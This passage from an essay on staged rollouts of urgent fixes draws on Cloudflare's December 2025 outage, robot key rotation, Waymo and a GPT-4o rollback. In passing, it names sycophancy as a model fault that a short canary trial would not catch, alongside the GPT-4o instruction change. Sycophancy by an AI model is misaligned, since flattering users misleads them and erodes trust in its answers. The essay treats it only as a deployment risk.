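The hardest number to estimate is f, and people in a hurry will probably guess too low. Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025 began when it urgently changed its firewall to scan a larger part of each request, to protect websites from a newly disclosed weakness in React, a popular tool for building them. According to Cloudflare (2025), it released this change gradually. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the change, so engineers switched the tool off through a system that reaches every server within seconds. This triggered an error that had been in the code for years. For about 25 minutes, the error affected websites that accounted for 28% of Cloudflare's traffic.

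The urgent fix went through stages and did no damage. The change that skipped the stages could have waited, since customers didn't depend on the testing tool. Engineers had used the off switch many times, but never on this type of rule. An emergency route should therefore be tested before an emergency. Cloudflare has since held a drill in which more than 200 employees practised using its emergency access.

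The damage that day was limited because Cloudflare was moving customers to a new version of its traffic software, and the error occurred only in the old one. Running two versions had helped less in November because both depended on the same faulty file. The new version returned error pages, and the old one rated all visitors as bots, which caused some websites to block real people.

An urgent fix can often go through the stages in minutes instead of skipping them. In December, automatic alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident three minutes after the change went out. If the company had first switched off the tool on 1% of its servers and waited ten minutes, it would very likely have caught the fault there. Ten minutes is long enough to reveal crashes, but not sycophancy or wrong payment dates. Still, such a short pause delays the fix so little that skipping it makes sense only when minutes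 matter, as they might during an attack already under way.

Some changes are hard to stage because agents have to make them together. *ICAN-Deploy* (2026), which proposes a canary method for robots, discusses replacing the keys that establish each robot's identity. If robots switch one at a time, the fleet has mixed identities for a while, but if they all switch at once, no small group tests the change first.

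Operators can also reduce the danger immediately with a temporary measure and release the permanent fix in stages. Waymo kept its cars off roads likely to flood while it worked on new software, and OpenAI changed GPT-4o's instructions the night before it began the slower rollback to the old version. A temporary measure lowers h, which gives the operator time to test the permanent fix properly. But it also reaches the whole fleet without a trial, so it should be simple and easy to reverse.

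An operator that sends a fix to nearly everyone at once can still leave a small random group on the old version, provided the old fault isn't dangerous. Comparing the two groups over the following weeks would show whether the fix worked, which incident counts from before and after a release often can't show.
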